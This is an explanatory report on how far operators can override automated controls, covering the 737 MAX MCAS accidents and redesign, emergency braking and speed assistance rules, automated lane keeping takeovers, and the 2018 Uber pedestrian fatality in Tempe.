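In principle, the pilots of all three flights had complete authority over MCAS, because they could interrupt it with a thumb switch or disable it permanently with the cut-out switches. The FAA concluded from the flight to Jakarta that an average crew with no prior knowledge could diagnose and handle the fault using existing procedures. That conclusion rested on one success, by a crew who had an off-duty pilot in the cockpit. Two other crews then failed to handle much the same fault, even though the second had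 the new instructions.

Before using the cutout switches, a crew had to recognise a runaway stabiliser, and MCAS did not look much like one. It stopped whenever the pilot trimmed against it and started again after a pause, so the thumb switches seemed to work. The trim wheel turning by itself was not a clear sign either, because another automatic function, Speed Trim, also moves the stabiliser during manual flight. Boeing had left MCAS out of the flight manual and the training, so the first two crews could not have known what to look for.

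The louder alarms indicated problems other than a faulty angle-of-attack sensor. The stick shaker warned of a stall, and disagreeing airspeed readings led the Lion Air captain to ask for the airspeed checklist. An alert that the two angle-of-attack readings disagreed could have directed the crew to the sensors. Boeing had meant this alert to be standard, but it worked only if the airline had bought an optional display.

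Pulling back on the control column, the most natural way to resist a falling nose, did not stop MCAS. On earlier 737s, pulling back also cuts off automatic nose-down trim. Boeing had a sensible reason to bypass that feature for MCAS, since a pilot approaching a stall is normally pulling back.

The timing of an override matters as much as access to it. The cut-out switches work well if the crew trim the aircraft before disconnecting the motor, but if the stabiliser is still far out of place, using them removes the quickest way to put it back. The Lufthansa crew near Bilbao, by contrast, could hold their aircraft level while they looked for the right switch.

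### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Boeing classified an unwanted MCAS command as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The class decides how reliable a system has to be and how much protection it needs, and Boeing's choice depended on what pilots would do. It told the NTSB that it had assumed, based on FAA guidance, that:

- pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement and could counter it with the normal controls, without a special procedure;
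- they would not need exceptional skill or strength;
- they would act immediately to reduce the force on the column, for example by re-trimming;
- they would follow the emergency steps they had memorised.

This gave the pilot about four seconds to notice and react, during which the stabiliser, moving at 0.27 degrees per second, would travel just over one degree. On both accident flights, the captain first trimmed nose-up 11 or 12 seconds after MCAS began to move the stabiliser, when MCAS had already finished its command. A congressional investigation later found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had described the result as catastrophic.

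The third assumption was largely correct. The Lion Air captain re-trimmed more than 20 times, often within a few seconds. Boeing had counted on this response to end the problem, but each time he re-trimmed, he reset MCAS, which then activated again.

Boeing tested the hazard with pilots in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but left out the stick shaker and the speed and altitude messages that the same sensor fault would produce. The test therefore measured how pilots respond to a moving stabiliser when nothing else is wrong. In March 2016 Boeing decided to extend MCAS to low speeds, repeated the simulator assessment and left the hazard classification unchanged.

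The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once would affect pilots. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said that the assumptions used in certification did not match the experience of real crews. The NTSB also criticized the FAA, whose guidance allowed manufacturers to assume that pilots would respond immediately but included no method for accounting for competing alarms.

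### The redesign

Boeing kept MCAS, because without it or something similar the aircraft would not meet the rules on column force. The changes that the FAA approved in November 2020 each answer a particular failure:

| What went wrong | What Boeing changed |
|---|---|
| One false sensor could trigger MCAS | The computers compare both sensors and block MCAS if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees |
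| MCAS acted again each time the pilot trimmed | It acts once per high-angle event, and resets only after the angle has fallen again |
| Successive commands added up without limit | MCAS stops at a stabiliser position that leaves the pilots enough elevator to control the aircraft |
| Crews could not identify the fault among the alarms | The sensor-disagreement alert works on every aircraft, and crews have eight new or revised procedures and extra training |

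The sensors differed by about 20 degrees on Lion Air 610 and 59 on Ethiopian 302, so the first change alone would have kept MCAS off on both flights. With two sensors, the computers cannot determine which one is wrong, but MCAS can shut off when the two disagree, because pilots rarely need it. If both sensors failed in the same way, as two did near Bilbao, comparing them would not reveal the fault. MCAS could then move the stabiliser once, by at most 2.5 degrees, and the pilots could still control the aircraft with the column.

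The FAA also examined what would happen if a flight computer itself produced a false trim command. It found an extremely unlikely fault that would have required the crew to act promptly. Boeing added a monitor that lets the computers check each other's trim commands and shut down a false one.

The FAA no longer allowed safe flight after a stabiliser system failure to depend on how quickly the crew completed an emergency procedure. This is a sounder remedy than replacing the four-second response time with a longer one, because any fixed time will be too short for some crew on some day. However, it is possible only where engineers can limit the harm in advance, as they could here by capping the stabiliser's movement.

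### Who was to blame

Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors in the Lion Air crash. According to Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, they concluded that Boeing set off the chain of events, but that the crash would not have happened without the other factors. These included the badly calibrated sensor, the incomplete log entry, and weaknesses in flying and teamwork that had already appeared in the pilots' training.

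Boeing replied to that report by listing software changes that it said would prevent the same conditions "from ever happening again". During certification, Boeing had relied on the pilots to contain a false command. In a 2021 court agreement with families of those killed on flight 302, it accepted liability and agreed not to blame the pilots.

Flightradar24 reported that the Ethiopian investigators named only MCAS and its false sensor data as the probable cause. In an unusual step, American and French investigators published their own comments. The NTSB (2023) said that the Ethiopian investigation had paid too little attention to human performance. The Ethiopians also thought the sensor had an electrical fault, while the Americans thought it had probably hit a bird.

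John Lauber, a former NTSB member who later worked for Airbus, made a similar criticism in AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error*. He wanted a fuller account of why the crew had not taken effective action, which need not mean blaming them. The high thrust and the reconnected motor both made the aircraft harder to save. To know what a competent crew will do under six alarms, designers need to understand why these pilots made those choices. The NTSB's criticism of Boeing relies on that kind of evidence.

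### Rules on assumed crew responses since the accidents

In September 2019, the NTSB recommended that the FAA make manufacturers reconsider every safety assessment that assumed pilots would respond immediately and correctly to an unwanted control movement, on the 737 MAX and on all other US-certified airliners. Manufacturers would have to consider all the alerts that might accompany the fault. The NTSB also recommended developing validated ways to test assumptions about pilots, and cockpit systems that show a crew which action to take first.

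Congress passed an aircraft certification law in December 2020 that directed the FAA to require realistic assumptions about pilots' response times. The law also set a deadline after which new airliners would need an alerting system that helps pilots prioritise. Two years later Congress exempted the versions of the MAX that were still awaiting approval. In exchange it required the MAX fleet to have an additional source of angle-of-attack data and a way to silence a false stick shaker. The European regulator, EASA, had already allowed crews to silence the stick shaker when it cleared the MAX to fly again in January 2021. Letting crews silence it is a modest change, but it removes one of the alarms that competed for the crews' attention.

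EASA has since addressed the wider question in its guidance on machine learning in aviation, which reached its second edition in 2024. The guidance distinguishes two kinds of "human-AI teaming". In cooperation, the system carries out tasks assigned in advance to help the human reach a goal, and the human keeps full authority. In collaboration, the human and the system work on a problem together and can reassign tasks as they go, and the human has only partial authority. Collaboration also requires shared awareness of the situation, so each must be able to identify what the other is doing and why. In November 2025 EASA proposed formal specifications for trustworthy AI that cover both assistance and teaming.

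By that standard, MCAS gave its pilots the authority that goes with cooperation but not the information they needed to use it. But the guidance covers systems that learn from data, and MCAS followed a fixed rule, so a similar system today would still fall under the ordinary certification requirements.

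## Automatic braking and speed assistance in cars

Boeing allowed pilots about four seconds to notice a false MCAS command and counter it. In a car approaching a stopped vehicle at 90 km/h, automatic braking may start less than two seconds before the crash. The driver and the controller often disagree about whether to brake at all, because the driver may be able to steer around the obstacle instead.

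### The last moment to brake and the last moment to steer

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) usually measures its margin as time to collision, which, like TCAS's tau, is the distance to the obstacle divided by the closing speed *v*. A car travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) towards a stationary car 50 m ahead has a time to collision of 2 seconds.

A car that brakes at a constant deceleration *a* needs a distance of *v*²/(2*a*) to stop. Dividing by *v* gives the last moment to brake. At 8 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road, that is

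*v*/(2*a*) = 25/(2 × 8) ≈ 1.6 seconds before impact.

To steer clear, the driver has to move sideways by about the width of a car. At a sideways acceleration of 7 m/s², moving 1.8 m takes

√(2 × 1.8/7) ≈ 0.7 seconds.

A driver who means to steer around the obstacle can therefore act nearly a second later than the brakes must, and will see timely braking as unnecessary. The controller cannot safely wait to see what the driver does. If it starts braking only 0.7 seconds before impact, with 18 m left, the car still hits the obstacle at about 66 km/h.

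The last moment to brake comes earlier as speed rises, while the time needed to move sideways stays the same. The two are equal when

*v* = 2 × 8 × √(2 × 1.8/7) ≈ 11.5 m/s, or about 41 km/h.

Below that speed, the controller can wait until it is too late to steer around the obstacle and still brake in time. If the car ahead is moving at a constant speed, *v* is the closing speed, so a car closing on another at 36 km/h on a motorway is also below the crossover. The conflict is therefore greatest when a fast car approaches something stationary or slow.

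These figures overstate the advantage of steering. They leave out the time it takes to turn the wheel and apply only if the next lane is empty, and a sideways acceleration of 7 m/s² is close to the limit of what tyres can do. At a gentler 3 m/s², the sideways move takes 1.1 seconds and the crossover speed rises to about 63 km/h.

### From warning to full braking

Most systems first warn the driver with a sound and a light, then brake partially, and then brake fully. UN Regulation 152, which sets the European requirements for automatic emergency braking, normally requires the warning at least 0.8 seconds before emergency braking for another car. At 90 km/h, the warning must therefore come about 2.4 seconds before impact for the car to stop in time.

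Partial braking is a compromise between acting and waiting. Suppose the car in the example brakes at only 4 m/s² for the first half-second, while the controller checks that the obstacle is real, and then brakes at 8 m/s². It hits the obstacle at about 32 km/h, compared with 49 km/h if it had not braked during that half-second. Full braking from the start would have stopped it in time. If the obstacle turns out not to be real, the half-second of partial braking slows the car by only about 7 km/h.

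If the driver brakes too gently in an emergency, the controller adds force. Regulation 152 requires a way for the driver to interrupt automatic braking. The manufacturer can choose any positive action that shows the driver is aware of the emergency, such as pressing the accelerator to the floor or using the indicator. Some cars also treat a sharp turn of the steering wheel as a sign that the driver has taken over.

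An automatic braking controller cannot reliably infer a driver's intent from the accelerator or the steering. A driver may floor the accelerator after mistaking it for the brake. Steering is better evidence, but it comes late. A driver who plans to swerve one second before impact has not yet turned the wheel when the controller must start braking, so the controller can stop braking once the driver steers but cannot avoid the first jolt.

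### What the US rule requires

US carmakers first adopted automatic emergency braking (AEB) voluntarily. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, reports in *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) that 20 manufacturers have fulfilled a 2016 pledge to fit AEB to at least 95% of their light vehicles. The pledge set a low standard, since a system could meet it by slowing the car by 10 mph in either of two tests, one at 12 mph and the other at 25 mph.

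NHTSA wanted stricter requirements for automatic emergency braking (AEB) because most deaths and injuries happen above 25 mph. In 2024 it adopted Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127), which it expected to save at least 362 lives and prevent or lessen 24,321 injuries a year. Under the rule, AEB must operate between 10 and 145 km/h for vehicles ahead, and between 10 and 73 km/h for pedestrians. In track tests, the car must not touch the target. Test speeds go up to 100 km/h when a robot also presses the brake pedal, and 80 km/h when the pedal is not pressed.

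To stop in time from 80 km/h, a car braking at 8 m/s² must start at least 1.4 seconds before impact. A car that passes the test must therefore brake while an alert driver could still avoid the collision by steering. The original version of Regulation 152 largely avoided this overlap. It required cars to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle only from speeds up to about 40 km/h, and at 60 km/h it allowed an impact at 35 km/h. A car braking at 8 m/s² can meet that limit by starting about 0.7 seconds before impact, just as it becomes too late to steer clear.

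FMVSS 127 also has two tests for needless braking, according to *FMVSS 127 AEB Testing Overview* by 4activeSystems, a company that sells test equipment. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those used to cover roadworks. In the other, it drives between two stationary vehicles on either side of its path. NHTSA chose these tests because they represent common situations that had given existing systems trouble, and it accepts that they are not comprehensive.

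The rule forbids a control whose only purpose is to turn off automatic emergency braking (AEB), with some exceptions for law enforcement. AEB may switch itself off when it detects a malfunction or when the driver selects a setting that interferes with it, such as a towing mode.

### The manufacturers' objections

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a trade group for most large carmakers, has asked a federal court to review the rule. It had earlier joined Toyota and Volkswagen in asking NHTSA to soften the requirements. They argued that cars would have to brake earlier to avoid all contact at high speed, and would therefore brake needlessly more often. Toyota pointed out that engineers can program a system to account for curves and parked cars, but not for what the driver ahead intends to do. Volkswagen made a similar point about pedestrians, who may change course to avoid the car.

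NHTSA called the objection speculative because nobody had shown how much needless braking would increase. It had no such data either, and its analysis assumed that the rate would stay the same as in existing cars. That assumption is hard to defend for cars that have to predict further ahead. NHTSA's stronger argument was that the rule's benefits are 17 to 21 times its costs, so needless braking would have to cancel about 94% of the benefits before the costs exceeded what remained.

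But that compares the rule with having no rule, and Toyota and Volkswagen were asking for a milder one that allowed contact at up to 10 km/h. NHTSA estimated that the change would cause 2,192 more minor injuries to pedestrians, 34 more moderate or serious ones and one more death a year. This would cost $179.1 million, or 4.9% of the benefit of pedestrian braking. A fairly small rise in needless braking could outweigh that loss.

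The change would do little to prevent needless braking, however. A car that brakes from speed *v* and may hit the target at speed *u* can start later by

*u*²/(2*av*) = 2.8²/(2 × 8 × 22.2) ≈ 0.02 seconds

at 80 km/h. That is far too short for the controller to learn anything about the driver's intentions.

The manufacturers had a better case on test variability. They wanted a car to pass if it avoided contact in, for example, five runs out of seven, but NHTSA requires it to succeed in every run. The Alliance cited the agency's own research on three vehicles, in which the time to collision at the start of braking varied by at least 0.15 seconds. A car that starts braking 0.15 seconds late from 80 km/h hits the target at about 26 km/h. To be sure of passing, a manufacturer has to make the car brake roughly 0.15 seconds earlier, seven times the change required by the ban on light contact. The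 research covered only speeds of 16 to 40 km/h, so the variation at 80 km/h may differ. NHTSA replied that other brake tests allow repeated attempts to make up for differences between human test drivers, but that robots do the braking in this one.

The Alliance and Volkswagen also wanted a switch to turn automatic braking off. They cited racetracks, off-road driving, parades and cars following cycling races, where close approaches are normal, and the case of a kayak on the roof overhanging the sensors. NHTSA answered that a well-designed system would detect the kayak and deactivate itself, and that carmakers could build track cars that are not for public roads. The first answer requires the controller to detect that its own sensors are misleading it, which Jalaeian and colleagues warn automation cannot reliably do.

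NHTSA plans to address needless braking after it occurs, through investigations and recalls. The Alliance thought it unfair to punish carmakers for a side effect of the rule. It compared needless braking to the injuries caused by early airbags, which inflated with the force that regulations then required. NHTSA rejected the comparison because the rule does not require cars to brake needlessly.

### The rule's status in 2026

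The court case has been on hold since February 2025, according to the National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. The deadline for most manufacturers is still September 2029, but in November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving it to September 2031. NHTSA's announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, explains that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". In preliminary tests, 2025 model-year cars still had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in poor light. The agency also asked for data on needless braking, which it lacked in 2024.

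A further reason given in the notice, as quoted in Land Line's *NHTSA*, is that the law would prohibit the sale of vehicles that carmakers could not certify by 2029. NHTSA had been more optimistic in 2024, when it pointed to IIHS tests at 70 km/h in which the share of cars that avoided a stationary target every time rose from 10% to 56% in one model year. The campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay unnecessary and dangerous in a statement reproduced by Perez (2026) in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*.

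### Speed assistance in the European Union

The EU took nearly the opposite approach to speeding. Since July 2024, it has required every new car sold there to have intelligent speed assistance, which compares the car's speed with a limit taken from road signs, a digital map, or both. When the driver exceeds the limit, the car may beep, vibrate, push the accelerator pedal back against the driver's foot, or reduce power. The last two are soft limits, since the driver can go faster by pressing harder. The driver must be able to switch the system off, but it must come back on whenever the car starts.

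| | US emergency braking (FMVSS 127) | European emergency braking (Regulation 152, original form) | EU speed assistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the controller must do | Avoid all contact in tests at up to 100 km/h | Avoid a stationary car from up to about 40 km/h; reduce the impact above that | Warn the driver, resist the accelerator or ease off the power |
| Pushing through | Left to the manufacturer | Must be possible | Must be possible |
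| Off switch | Forbidden, with exceptions | Allowed; resets at the next start | Required; resets at the next start |

European regulators wanted to reduce speeding because it makes crashes more likely and more severe. A car at 60 km/h has 44% more kinetic energy than one at 50 km/h. Carmakers objected that signs differ between countries and maps go out of date, so drivers would get many false warnings. The technical rules allow some error, requiring the system to identify the limit correctly over at least 90% of the distance in a road test. A driver who covers 50 km a day could therefore have the wrong limit for 5 km.

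With speed-limit data that unreliable, a hard limit would be dangerous. A car that misread a sign on a slip road could hold its driver to 40 km/h in motorway traffic. A soft limit gives up little safety, because speeding rarely becomes an emergency within a second or two, and the driver has time to look at the sign and decide.

### What happens on the road

Researchers cannot directly count the crashes that automatic emergency braking (AEB) prevents, so they usually compare two kinds of crash. AEB should reduce how often a car hits the one ahead, but should not change how often another car hits it from behind. Suppose cars without AEB have 100 crashes of each kind. If cars with AEB hit the car ahead 50 times and are hit from behind 100 times, AEB has halved the crashes it was meant to prevent.

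Using data on 98 million vehicles, a partnership between NHTSA and several carmakers reported in 2025 that AEB reduced crashes into the vehicle ahead by 46% in cars from the 2015 to 2017 model years and by 52% in those from 2021 to 2023. Both figures are close to the 50% that IIHS estimated in 2020. For crashes with pedestrians and cyclists, the partnership found a reduction of only 9%, while IIHS had estimated 25 to 27% for pedestrians. Darkness may limit the benefit, since NHTSA reports that 77% of pedestrian deaths happen in the dark.

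The method can make harm from needless braking look like an extra benefit. If needless braking caused 10% more crashes from behind, the second figure in the example would rise from 100 to 110, and the calculated reduction would rise from 50% to 55%.

Evidence on needless braking comes mostly from complaints and recalls. In 2021 Tesla recalled 11,704 cars after a software update caused false warnings and sudden braking, an error it could fix with another update. In 2024 NHTSA upgraded an investigation of nearly 3 million Honda Accords and CR-Vs after more than a thousand complaints of braking without an obstacle. An investigation of Freightliner trucks that began with 18 such complaints was still open after more than three years, according to Land Line. Complaints show that the problem exists but not how common it is, because most drivers who feel a brief jolt never report it.

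Drivers seem to leave automatic emergency braking (AEB) on even where they can turn it off. According to the petitions that NHTSA summarises, Volkswagen followed more than 30,000 cars in Europe over 12 million trips, and only 0.2% of the cars had AEB turned off more than ten times. The petitioners concluded that drivers turned it off on less than 0.005% of trips. That figure is doubtful because it equals 60 cars times ten trips, divided by 12 million, which leaves out those cars' trips beyond the tenth and any trips the other cars made with AEB off. If each of the other cars had AEB off for ten trips, the share would be about 2.5%. Either rate is low, though NHTSA doubted that American drivers would behave the same way.

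Drivers have accepted lane-keeping systems less readily. In 2016, IIHS researchers checked cars brought to dealerships for service and found that 93% had front crash prevention switched on, but only about half had the lane systems on. By 2024, nearly nine in ten had the lane systems on. A lane system acts many times on an ordinary drive, often when the driver is drifting on purpose, while most drivers rarely feel the emergency brake. The increase suggests that drivers will tolerate frequent interventions that are gentle and accurate enough.

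British field trials between 2004 and 2006 gave drivers a speed limiter that they could override. It reduced speeding, but drivers tended to override it on the roads where they perhaps needed it most, and the drivers who overrode it most were those who would have benefited most from it. A limiter that drivers can override therefore helps people who speed by accident more than people who speed deliberately.

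Switching off a controller can also remove protection that nobody has replaced, as when Uber disabled the factory emergency braking on a Volvo it was using to test automated driving.

### Driver authority until grave risk

In *Driver Override for Safety-Critical Vehicles and Networks*, published by the engineers' association SAE, Atkins (2009) argues that the operator should have ultimate authority until the vehicle meets "grave risk". The automation should then override the operator, but only to restore a safe state. Atkins developed the idea for aircraft that are about to hit terrain or are damaged, and then discussed how to apply it to road vehicles. Auto GCAS follows much the same principle.

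Such a system must track the vehicle's state, predict the risk over the next few seconds, plan an escape, and warn the operator if there is time. It has to act just before the risk becomes serious, so it must predict at least as far ahead as the escape takes. For the car at 90 km/h, it must predict at least 1.6 seconds ahead, or 2.4 seconds if it warns the operator first.

Predictions get worse quickly over such intervals. If a pedestrian may speed up or slow down by 1 m/s², the uncertainty in position after *t* seconds is *t*²/2 metres in either direction, or about 0.25 m after 0.7 seconds, 1.3 m after 1.6 seconds and 2.9 m after 2.4 seconds. A car is about 1.8 m wide, so a controller often cannot predict 2.4 seconds ahead whether the pedestrian will be in the car's path.

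The controller also has to predict what the driver will do. When a car approaches a stationary car at 90 km/h, the risk becomes grave 1.6 seconds before impact if the driver is looking at a phone, but only about 0.7 seconds before if the driver is watching the road and ready to steer. A camera that tracks the driver's eyes can help distinguish these cases, but it would have to be very reliable, because a crash is so much worse than a needless jolt. If the designer counts a crash as 1,000 times worse, the controller should brake unless it estimates a probability above 99.9% that the driver will steer clear in time. Even when the camera shows that drivers are alert, the controller will therefore still have good reason to brake for many who were about to steer.

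## Taking over from an automated driving system

Emergency braking is meant for drivers who leave too little margin. In an automated car, however, the controller steers, accelerates and brakes, and the person in the driver's seat may be the one who wants to slow down sooner. They can add margin only by taking over, which takes time, and they may have been reading a moment earlier.

### Braking, steering or switching off

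*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive the car by themselves on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The first version allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h. The 2023 version allows up to 130 km/h if the car can also change lanes by itself to reach a safer stopping place. The driver may do other things but must remain able to take over.

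A driver can take over by braking, steering or pressing a switch. Braking harder than the system overrides its braking command. Turning the wheel overrides its steering once the driver exceeds a threshold of force and duration, which the manufacturer must vary partly according to whether the driver seems attentive (looking at the road or mirrors, for instance). The switch must be protected against accidental presses and work only when the driver has control of the steering.

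A driver can override an automated driving system without deactivating it. If the driver brakes with both hands off the wheel, the car slows down, but the system keeps steering and prompts the driver to take over. Braking or accelerating deactivates the system only when the driver is also holding the wheel, because otherwise nobody would be steering.

The accelerator gives the driver less power to override the system than the brake does. Pressing it may override the system's speed, but not so far that the active system violates the regulation's requirements. A driver can therefore widen the safety margin at any time, but has to take full control before narrowing it below the legal minimum.

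All of this concerns takeovers that the driver starts, usually after seeing something worrying. These need controls that respond at once. The system can also request a takeover because it is about to reach a limit. The driver may then have no idea what is happening, so the request has to come early enough to give them time to find out.

### How close the car may follow

Up to 60 km/h, the regulation requires a following distance of at least

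*d* = *v* × *t*,

where the time gap *t* rises from 1.0 second at 7 km/h to 1.6 seconds at 60 km/h. A car must keep 10.8 m at 30 km/h and 26.7 m at 60 km/h, and a bus or lorry needs 40 m at the higher speed. Above 60 km/h, national traffic rules set the distance.

The regulation does not explain these figures, but they fit a simple calculation. Suppose the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s². The automated car responds a second later at 5 m/s², the most it can use before its braking counts as an emergency manoeuvre. At 60 km/h (16.7 m/s) it needs a gap of

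16.7 × 1 + (16.7²/2) × (1/5 − 1/8) ≈ 27 m.

The same calculation gives 10.9 m at 30 km/h. A controller that reacts in less than a second has some margin, so the minimum is reasonable on a dry road with good brakes.

The margin is thinner when another vehicle cuts in. The system has to avoid a slower vehicle that moves into its lane only if the time to collision at that point exceeds

*v*/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds,

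where *v* is the closing speed in metres per second. If the other car is 36 km/h slower, this comes to about 1.2 seconds, or 12 m. Its sideways movement must also have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. Many drivers would have eased off well before that, perhaps because the other car was stuck behind a lorry and obviously about to pull out. The regulation does ask for "anticipatory behaviour", but attaches no number to it.

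### Ten seconds to respond

When the system requests a takeover, it must continue to drive in the meantime. At 130 km/h, a request that the driver ignores would run like this:

| Time after the request | What the car does | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Shows a warning, with a sound or vibration, and stops any film on its screens | 0 m |
| 4 seconds at the latest | Strengthens the warning and adds vibration | 144 m |
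| 10 seconds at the earliest | Switches on the hazard lights and starts to slow down | 361 m |
| About 19 seconds | Comes to a halt, if it brakes at 4 m/s² | 524 m |

The last stage is called a minimum risk manoeuvre. The car stops in its lane or, if it can change lanes safely, somewhere safer. It may accept thinner safety margins to get there. In an ordinary lane change it must not make a car approaching from behind brake harder than 3 m/s², but here it may aim for a limit of 3.7 m/s². After stopping, the car won't move off again without the driver.

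When an event such as a motorway exit is known in advance, the system must request a takeover early enough that it can still stop before reaching it. By the figures in the table, that means more than half a kilometre before the exit. For unexpected roadworks, it must make the request as soon as it detects them. If it detects them 150 m ahead at 130 km/h, it has about four seconds, less than the driver's ten, so it must handle the roadworks itself. A severe failure may also cause the car to begin stopping immediately.

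The ten seconds help only if somebody is there to respond, so the system must confirm this at least every 30 seconds by two signs, such as blinking and deliberate head movements. If it can't, it warns the driver, and it must request a takeover within another 15 seconds. In the slowest case, a driver could lose consciousness just after a successful check and the car would begin to stop 55 seconds later, after almost 2 km. The car drives normally throughout, so the delay matters only if something happens that the system can't handle.

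### When the car may refuse

The regulation's introduction states that the driver can override the system "at any time", but the detailed rules allow exceptions. If the system detects that the driver's input creates an imminent risk of collision, it may reduce or suppress the effect of that input on any control. A risk is imminent if braking at less than 5 m/s² could not avoid the collision. During an emergency manoeuvre, the system may also delay switching itself off until the danger has passed.

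A driver who has been watching a film might hear an alarm, grab the wheel and jerk it towards a lorry in the next lane. If the automated system blocked that movement, it could save several lives, and the driver would not have wanted the car to swerve into the lorry.

Suppose an unlit car has stopped in the lane and the sensors have missed it. The driver sees it and swerves towards a car alongside, which the sensors have detected. A sideswipe may be much better than hitting a stationary car at 130 km/h. But the controller has no data on the stopped car, so it can compare the swerve only with continuing along an apparently empty road, and it may suppress the driver's steering. Drivers often take over because they have seen something the sensors have missed, and the controller's assessment of their steering is least reliable in those cases.

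The clause permits suppression but does not require it. Two cars approved under the same regulation could therefore respond differently to the same movement of the steering wheel, and their owners may not know how theirs will respond.

### When the driver must keep watching

UN Regulation 171 covers systems that can steer and control speed but only assist the driver. Under its text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, drivers remain responsible and must permanently monitor their surroundings and the system. The Star's *UN* (2024) reported that the regulation would take effect in September 2024.

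On a clear motorway, a passenger might not be able to tell a car with a Regulation 157 system from one with a Regulation 171 system. Under Regulation 157, the system has to manage the situation until the driver takes over, and stop if the driver never does. Under Regulation 171, the driver is supposed to notice the problem and correct it, with or without a warning, and so supply any safety margin that the controller lacks.

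### Tempe, 18 March 2018

Uber relied on the same arrangement when it tested automated cars in Arizona. One of them, a modified Volvo XC90, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe at 9:58 p.m. The road was dry and lit, and the car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes, according to the NTSB.

The car was travelling at about 45 mph (20 m/s). Its sensors first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was some 113 m away. Braking at less than 2 m/s², about as hard as for an ordinary traffic light, would have stopped it in time. But the software kept reclassifying her, as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and after each change it discarded the record of her earlier movement, which it needed to predict her path. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* quotes the investigators as finding that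 the design made no allowance for jaywalkers.

With 1.2 seconds left, the software recognised a bicycle moving into the car's path. It then did nothing for a second. Uber had programmed this delay, which it called "action suppression", to prevent violent reactions to false alarms, as IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* explains. At 8 m/s², a car that started to brake at once would have hit her at about 15 km/h. One that waited a second would still have been doing 66 km/h. (Real brakes take a moment to build up force, so both figures are a little low.)

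Uber also restrained the software in another way besides the delay. If the braking that Uber allowed could not prevent a crash altogether, the software would not brake as hard as possible to lessen the impact, as Fox Business' *New NTSB report in fatal crash involving self-driving car* also reported. The rule is odd, since pedestrians usually survive being hit at 15 km/h but often die when hit at 66 km/h.

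Uber switched off the Volvo's factory-installed emergency braking whenever Uber's own software was driving. According to Streetsblog USA's *Uber's Software Flaws Led to Fatal Crash* (2019), this was to prevent stop-and-go driving. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives two technical reasons: the two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between commands if both systems sent one. Uber resolved this authority conflict before the journey by disabling one of the two controllers.

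Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the encounter with its emergency braking switched on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product, but the results suggest that leaving the system on would probably have prevented the collision or made it less severe. Uber could also have avoided switching it off. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and left Volvo's emergency braking on.

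Each of these choices makes some sense as a way to avoid needless braking, but together they left the operator in the driver's seat to do all the hard braking in an emergency. Uber had removed the second operator from its test cars a few months before the crash. The remaining operator was streaming a television programme on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. According to Just Auto, she turned the wheel less than a second before the car hit Herzberg and braked less than a second afterwards.

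Accounts differ on whether the car warned her. KQED, reporting the preliminary findings, said it was not designed to. IEEE Spectrum describes an alert that came with the suppression, while the final timeline puts an alert 0.2 seconds before impact. By any of these accounts, she had at most about a second of warning.

Tempe police concluded that an attentive operator could have avoided the crash. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause but criticised Uber for failing to guard against it. Uber had relied on her attention as the last safeguard, although people tend to stop watching a machine after it has worked properly for hours.

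### Can a supervisor supply the missing margin?

Even a supervisor who never looks away has a timing problem. Suppose a car at 20 m/s normally begins to brake at a gentle 4 m/s² when it approaches a stationary obstacle. It would start 2.5 seconds before reaching it. A supervisor who sees the obstacle expects this, and finds out that the car isn't braking only when those 2.5 seconds remain. If it takes 1.5 seconds to realise this and press the pedal, 20 m are left, and braking at 8 m/s² leaves an impact at

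√(20² − 2 × 8 × 20) ≈ 8.9 m/s, or about 32 km/h.

To do better, the supervisor has to brake before the controller normally would. This interrupts the controller at nearly every obstacle it was about to handle correctly, which leaves little reason to use it.

Experiments suggest that some drivers wait for the car to act even when they can see a hazard. In 2018, Victor and colleagues at Volvo published tests in which 76 people supervised a highly reliable automated car on a test track. After about half an hour, the car ahead changed lanes and revealed a stationary object, which the automated car did not avoid. Twenty-one of the drivers (28%) hit it, although they had been looking at it. Many had apparently expected the car to avoid it, so reminders to keep their eyes on the road and hands on the wheel did not solve the problem.

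Other studies have measured how quickly drivers take over when the car does ask them to. Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 studies in 2019 and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. Drivers were faster when the situation was urgent and slower when holding a phone or tablet. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) tested 26 drivers in a simulator at 70 mph. The median time was about 4.6 seconds for drivers with nothing else to do and 6.1 seconds for those who were reading, but individual times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds. Some of those drivers would have exceeded the ten seconds in Regulation 157, although they faced no emergency and were under no pressure to hurry.

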